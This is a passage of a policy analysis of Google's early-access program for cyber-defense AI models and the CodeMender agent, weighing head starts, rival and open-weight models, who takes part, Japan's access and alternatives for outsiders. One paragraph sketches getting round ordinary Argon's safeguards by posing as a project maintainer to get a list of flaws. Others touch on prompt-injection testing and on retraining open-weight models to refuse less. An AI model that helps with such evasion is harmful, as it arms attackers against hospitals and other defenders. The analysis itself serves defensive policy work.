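Attackers may already know about some of the flaws that Argon or Carbon finds. But Mandiant's mean time to exploit, seven days before the patch, doesn't show how soon attackers would find them, because it covers only flaws that attackers used and a few extreme cases can pull it down. For example, the mean would be the same if attackers used nine flaws one day after the patch and a tenth 79 days before it.

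Keeping a model away from attackers does not protect against flaws they found without it. For those flaws, a hospital needs good tools as early as possible, and it makes little difference whether anyone else has them. Exclusive access matters for flaws that attackers would find only with the new model.

New models also arrive before participants have dealt with the findings from the last one. Google announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, and released Neon 21 days after that. The Free Press Journal says Neon replaces Argon. A hospital that took 70 days to approve a patch would still be working on Argon's first findings three weeks after Neon came out. Diario TI reports that Larry Dignan of Constellation Research said Google's faster releases may leave businesses in general less time to evaluate and adopt each model.

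Google acknowledged in July that AI agents were becoming more capable of finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them (Popa and Flynn, 2026). If that is also true of Fairwind participants, they find more flaws than they fix during each head start.

### Models that Google cannot hold back

Google can delay only its own models. If another company already sells an equally capable model, keeping attackers away from Gemini for 13 days achieves much less.

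Rival models were close to Google's from the beginning. When Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were within three points of it on CyberGym, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about a week before Argon's head start began, and it came within a point of Argon on the repair test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was level with Argon on both repair and exploitation, so an attacker who could get past Astra's safeguards had little reason to wait for 13 October.

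Carbon's head start was probably worth more. Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by more than 12 points on ExploitGym, and turning flaws into working exploits is the ability Google had most reason to keep from attackers.

A rival model that matches Gemini in skill may still refuse to help an attacker, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict security work too. Diario TI noted that on the day Google announced Carbon, Anthropic published a report on an unreleased model that had chained vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems, which means using several in sequence so that each gets the attacker a little further. Anthropic too seems to have held back a model with serious offensive abilities.

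Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this strategy. Anyone can run one on their own computers, where the developer can't filter requests or close an account. Users can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests, and the developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

It is less clear how good these models are at attacking. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* gives the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 59 for Carbon. The gap is considerable, but the index combines nine tests of abilities such as coding and recalling facts, and a model could do badly on several of them and still write good exploits.

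The repair results suggest a smaller gap. Given four attempts at each task on CWE-bench v2, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired almost as many flaws as Argon. A repair test can't show whether the two models are as close at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are, withholding Argon would hardly slow an attacker willing to run a cheap model several times.

The advantage that Google's permissive versions give participants can also last only until open-weight developers catch up. If a freely available model can match Carbon's exploitation ability in six months, then even if Google restricts its own version for longer, participants have about six months before attackers gain that ability, which is still much longer than 13 days.

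### What participants keep after general release

Participants with access to Argon Cyber Permissive keep it after general release. How much this adds to the head start depends on how long the ordinary model's safeguards hold. If attackers could get around them on the first day, the head start on Argon was only 13 days. If the safeguards held for a year, participants would have more than a year to use abilities that attackers could not get from Argon.

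There is little public evidence on this. Google reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, no attacks succeeded against Carbon, compared with 0.7 percent against Argon. The test covers prompt injection, so it gives some evidence about whether a hostile file could mislead the hospital's agent, but it doesn't measure whether a thief with a paid account could get Carbon to write an exploit.

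The safeguards may also leave the search for flaws largely open. Google Cloud's warning about blocked requests mentions exploits and verification, but not requests to look for flaws. Blocking those would hinder programmers who want to check their own code. An attacker could give ordinary Argon a popular open-source program, pretend to maintain it and ask for a list of flaws, then write the exploit by hand or with another model. After general release, participants will therefore probably keep a much larger advantage in confirming flaws than in finding them.

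A better argument for Google's program is that one repair to shared software can protect many organizations. Suppose 5,000 hospitals use the same library to read laboratory messages. If the library's maker is a participant and repairs a flaw in ten days, the hospitals only have to install the new version. The head start could therefore be worthwhile even if most participants repaired nothing before it ended.

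The two open-source bugs that Google's team investigated show that such repairs happen, but not how many users installed the patches or how quickly. Publishing a patch also makes users who haven't installed it easier to attack, so a repair to a shared library may protect 4,000 hospitals but put the other 1,000 at greater risk for a while.

### How to test whether 13 days is enough

Google could count the serious flaws that participants found with a new model before its general release and calculate the share for which they had installed a patch by then. It would need the participants' help, because CodeMender's usage data includes the number of findings, but Google can't tell from that number when a hospital installed a repair on its live system. Separate figures for software makers and organizations that mainly use others' software would be more informative than one average, because a maker's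 patch still has to reach its customers.

Researchers could then examine the flaws that participants had not repaired in time. Once those flaws were patched, the researchers could give the old code to the ordinary version of the same model, rivals' public models and open-weight models. They would record which models found each flaw and which would write a working exploit for a user without special access.

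Suppose participants used Argon to find 100 serious flaws and had installed patches for 30 of them by 13 October. If ordinary Argon could find 50 of the other 70 but testers could get it to exploit only 5, the safeguards protected participants more than the 13-day head start did. If models that were already public could find and exploit nearly all 50, a longer head start would have helped very little. But if only Argon could find those 50 and testers could get it to exploit 40, an extra month might have prevented real attacks.

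Participants could also search their old logs for signs of each exploit. Attacks from before 30 September would mean someone had found the flaw without Argon. A sudden rise in attacks after 13 October would suggest that general release had helped attackers, although a patch published the same week could cause a similar rise.

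## Who takes part, who is left out and what they can use instead

To study the head start this way, researchers would need to know who the participants are, and Google has named only some of them. Flynn's launch post put the number at more than 650 and showed a selection of company logos. SiliconANGLE named three participants in September: Snowflake, CrowdStrike and Datadog. The French defense and technology group Thales is a fourth. These four are 0.6 percent of 650, and even fifty logos would represent less than 8 percent.

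All four sell software or security services to other organizations. They fit Google's categories of technology platforms and cybersecurity partners, but they don't show how many hospitals, power companies or water utilities have joined. Google has a good reason not to publish a full list, because it would show attackers which networks to break into to use a cyber model. But without one, patients can't tell whether their hospital takes part, and outsiders can't check whether Google favors the organizations that society depends on most.

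Ivan Fontarensky, chief technology officer of Thales's cybersecurity services, said that an early evaluation of CodeMender showed the potential to cut the time needed to discover vulnerabilities by more than 95 percent, Pogorelec reports. His statement includes no figures for flaws found or false alarms. Thales keeps the checking and repair of flaws under human oversight, so the time saved on the whole job is presumably much less than 95 percent.

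### Japan

On 17 November 2026 Google Cloud announced that it would give Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, Digital Agency, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure priority access to the model Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and the agent CodeMender. Its head, Thomas Kurian, had met Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, the day before. The fullest account is unwire.hk's *Google 防禦 AI 優先供日本政府 銀行及重要基建可率先使用* (2026), which is based partly on Google's announcement. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* also names both the model and the agent.

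The offer gave the Japanese organizations standing access to the version of Carbon that blocks less security work. "Early access" is a slightly misleading name for it, because ordinary Carbon had gone on general release a week earlier.

Google did not publish a full list of the organizations, the prices or the dates they could start. unwire.hk points out that priority access does not mean that all the organizations have deployed the tools. Reports on the announcement also don't specify who chooses the banks and infrastructure operators. If the Japanese government does, some of the power to select participants has moved from Google to a public authority.

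Google's offer of early access to Japan is probably part of Fairwind. Vazquez (2026) describes it in *Google dará a Japón acceso anticipado a su IA avanzada* as an extension of the early access program that Google opened in September, though he relies on a report by another news site, CryptoBriefing. The figure of 650 dates from 2 September, so it can't include any organization that joined in November.

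Katayama said in June, before Fairwind existed, that Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, had become eligible to use an advanced Google AI tool, according to Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*. Jiji Press does not name the tool, and Google announced its first cyber model about four weeks later. If all three banks and the two government bodies are now participants, nine of the 650 participants are publicly known, or 1.4 percent.

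Organizations in Japan disclosed 233 cyber incidents in October, about 2.4 times the previous monthly record. Part of the rise could be due to organizations disclosing more of their incidents. On 6 November the government set aside about 10 billion yen ($63 million) for emergency measures. About 2 billion yen will pay for using AI to search important government systems for vulnerabilities, 3.8 billion for protecting the Digital Agency's systems, and 4.1 billion for police equipment. Vazquez found no indication of how much of the money, if any, will go to Google.

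Google also offered Japan help that does not require access to a cyber model. Important government bodies and local authorities can get free scans of their systems, and Google's threat intelligence staff will share information about new attacks with the main ministries and infrastructure companies. Google also aims to work with Japanese companies to train a million people in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity by 2030. So far, this plan includes 10,000 free places on an AI course and 10,000 on a certification exam.

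The training may matter as much as the models. Japan is short about 170,000 cybersecurity workers, according to a report from a Google-backed initiative described in Mynavi News' *Google、NICTとデジタル庁への技術支援* (2026). About 80 percent of the missing workers are people who understand both the business and security, rather than highly technical specialists. In a hospital, this could be the manager who decides whether the booking site can go offline for an hour while the security team installs a patch.

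Other governments may also have access. Flynn says government agencies are among the participants, and an agency may prefer not to announce that it has joined.

### What organizations outside the program can use

An organization that Google turns down, or that never applies, still has several options, and some are free.

| Option | Who it is for | What it offers | What it lacks compared with Fairwind |
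|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender with ordinary models | Any Google Cloud customer | Finding, confirming and repairing flaws in the customer's own code | Early access, and the cyber models that some participants get |
| Scan for Good | Public services, critical infrastructure and nonprofits with few resources | A free search for openings visible from the internet, with help in closing them | A search of the source code that the organization controls itself |
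| Cyber clinics | US hospitals, school districts and local utilities | Free help from people | Access to Google's restricted models |
| Mantis | Anyone able to set it up | An open-source harness for finding and fixing bugs | A cyber model |

The first option is closest to what participants get. A clinic outside the program uses the same harness as a participating hospital, and often the same ordinary model, because some participants don't have the cyber models. The clinic is mainly at a disadvantage when it needs an exploit to confirm a flaw.

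Companies can also buy CodeMender as part of AI Threat Defense, Google's package with Wiz and Mandiant. Fujitsu is a launch partner for this product in Japan, where it combines Google's tools with its own security services (Fujitsu, 2026). The combination might suit an organization that has money but no security team. Fujitsu does not say that it takes part in Fairwind. Buying the package doesn't give customers access to a cyber model.

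Scan for Good requires less of the organization it helps. AI and human researchers look for weaknesses exposed to the internet, check that they are real and work with the affected organization to fix them, according to Wiz's announcement, *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026). Luttwak and Nagli say the effort has led to the repair of hundreds of exposures. Google DeepMind is a partner, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has offered guidance.

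An outside scan could help with the hospital's booking site, because anyone on the internet can reach the page that shows strangers' appointments. The flaw in its importer would be harder to find this way, because an outside researcher may not know the importer exists. The hospital also can't rerun the scan whenever it changes its code, as a CodeMender user can.

Outsiders can still benefit from a restricted model through Scan for Good. Argon was working through this service when it found the flaw in hospital software described earlier, so the affected hospitals needed neither access to the model nor staff who could use it. This is an attractive way to share a dangerous tool because only a few experts use the permissive model and they share only the findings. The number of experts limits how much the service can do. The "hundreds" of repaired exposures are a useful start, but one large organization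 could have that many.

The clinics offer help from people. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, has given $36 million to 35 of the clinics, which have supported more than 1,250 hospitals, public school districts and municipal utilities. That averages about 36 organizations per clinic and at most $29,000 of Google's money per organization. A hospital without a security team may benefit more from someone who sets up secure sign-in and installs overdue updates than from a model that finds many new flaws. But these clinics serve only the US, and a few visits can't replace regular searches of the code.

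Google also publishes Mantis, a harness that it uses to find and fix vulnerabilities and that anyone can use. Galloway and Zhang (2026) introduced it in *バグの発見と修正を支援するオープンソースの AI ハーネス、Mantis のスタートガイド*, published a week after Fairwind launched. Mantis weakens Flynn's argument that organizations using open-weight models have to build their tools from scratch, though someone still has to install it, choose a model and judge the results. With an inexpensive model as good at repair as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a skilled team could probably do a lot of this work without Google's permission.

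An organization can also apply for access to another company's tools. The Japanese insurer Daiichi Life has received approval to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos on systems holding data about 36.5 million customers, according to CNA's *Japan's Daiichi Life to deploy Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence, Nikkei reports*. The insurer plans to start in February 2027 at the earliest, about two months after the report. If Fairwind participants took as long, a 13-day head start would end before their first scan.

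### A private company decides who gets the best defenses

TecnoAndroid objects that Google decides for itself who gets protection, without approval from a public authority or debate in a parliament. Hospitals, small towns and medium-sized companies that don't meet Google's criteria have to work with weaker tools, though they did nothing wrong. TecnoAndroid argues that security should be a common good, but organizations now get it through private agreements with a technology company.

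TecnoAndroid's commentary overstates how little outsiders have, since it doesn't mention that they can use CodeMender with ordinary models. Hospitals are also among Google's priorities. But the commentary makes a good point that leaving out one organization can also put those connected to it at risk. Suppose a hospital takes part in Fairwind and the laboratory that sends it test results does not. An attacker who breaks into the laboratory can send hostile messages that the hospital's importer trusts.

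Outsiders may also soon have less time to repair flaws. Vazquez reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, plans to shorten the time before it discloses flaws, moving toward 30 days by 2028. If participants can repair their code faster than outsiders, the shorter deadlines will be hardest on software makers outside the program.

Google's main reply is that open access would also arm attackers. This is a strong argument for restricting the permissive models, especially the permissive version of Carbon, because ordinary Carbon is so good at writing exploits, but a weaker one for letting Google set the criteria in private and reject applicants without an appeal. Google could keep the restrictions and still publish more detailed criteria, or let an independent panel review refusals. Keeping some criteria secret would still help keep out impostors,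 but the panel could see the full criteria without publishing them.

Google could also argue that it can't vet everyone at once, though Flynn doesn't make this argument in his launch post. The argument is plausible, since Anthropic admits that some of its own decisions are running late. A shortage of staff would justify a waiting list with hospitals near the top, but it wouldn't explain why a rejected hospital can't find out what it needs to change.

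Flynn promises wider access and says that Google will work with industry, governments and leaders of the open-weight community to balance openness and security. He gives no dates or targets, so nobody can tell whether Google is behind schedule. Organizations admitted to the program are still treated unequally, as Carbon's staged release to participants showed.

EU competition law can in exceptional cases require a dominant company to supply others, though an applicant rejected from Fairwind would probably struggle to win such a case because rival models perform about as well as Google's on several tests. TecnoAndroid claims that no European rule requires companies to share critical defensive tools fairly or to publish their selection criteria. However, it examines only the EU's AI Act, which it says classifies AI systems by risk and does not deal with who should have access to defensive ones.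 That is too narrow a basis for a claim about all European law.

### Depending on a foreign supplier

Governments outside the US that are admitted also risk becoming dependent on Google. A ministry that has organized its repairs around CodeMender can't easily continue them if Google withdraws the tool. iMagazine's *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a Polish opinion column, argues that states are handing Big Tech the keys to their infrastructure because they have no alternative. That exaggerates Google's control, since CodeMender by default asks the customer before it changes a file.

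Masaaki Taira, formerly responsible for cybersecurity in Japan's government, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Япония переходит к активной киберзащите*, an interview published by Nippon.com. If the Strait of Hormuz closed, he says, countries that import oil through it could manage for a few months, but if the US government ordered Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model, access would end immediately. He was speaking about American models in general, not Fairwind.

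As an example of this danger, his interviewer notes that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, had Anthropic temporarily close worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, when Katayama announced that the three banks could use Google's tool, Anthropic's model was still unavailable in Japan.

Taira wants Japan to spread its risks and to specialize in areas where other countries will need its technology, such as AI for robots and medicine, so that a country that considered cutting Japan off would also have something to lose. He does not conclude that Japan should build everything itself. A fully Japanese system would need advanced chips, the rare metals in them, data centers and a base model, and he thinks Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete with models like Gemini.

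*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Japanese banks work with both Google and Anthropic. The government also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data about software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. With this data, Japanese agencies could act on some flaws without running the models themselves, but they would still depend on the companies to provide it.

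Having two suppliers helps if one raises its prices, has an outage or rejects an applicant. It helps much less against a US government order, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American and one order could cover all three. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy running on a ministry's own computers.

For customers that need more control, Google is expanding a version of its cloud in Japan that runs without an internet connection. The Japanese company NTT DATA can already install and operate it. That should make a sudden shutdown harder, although customers would presumably still need Google for new models and updates. In unwire.hk's account, Google does not say whether Carbon for Cyber or CodeMender will run on this version.

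Mynavi News reports that Japan's national communications research institute, NICT, is also building its own agent to find vulnerabilities in software for cars, medical devices and other connected equipment, using Gemini and several open-source tools supplied by Google. If Google withdrew its support, NICT could keep using the open-source tools but would have to replace Gemini with another model. Hospitals and ministries would keep the patches they had already installed, but would have to search for new flaws with whatever models they could still run.
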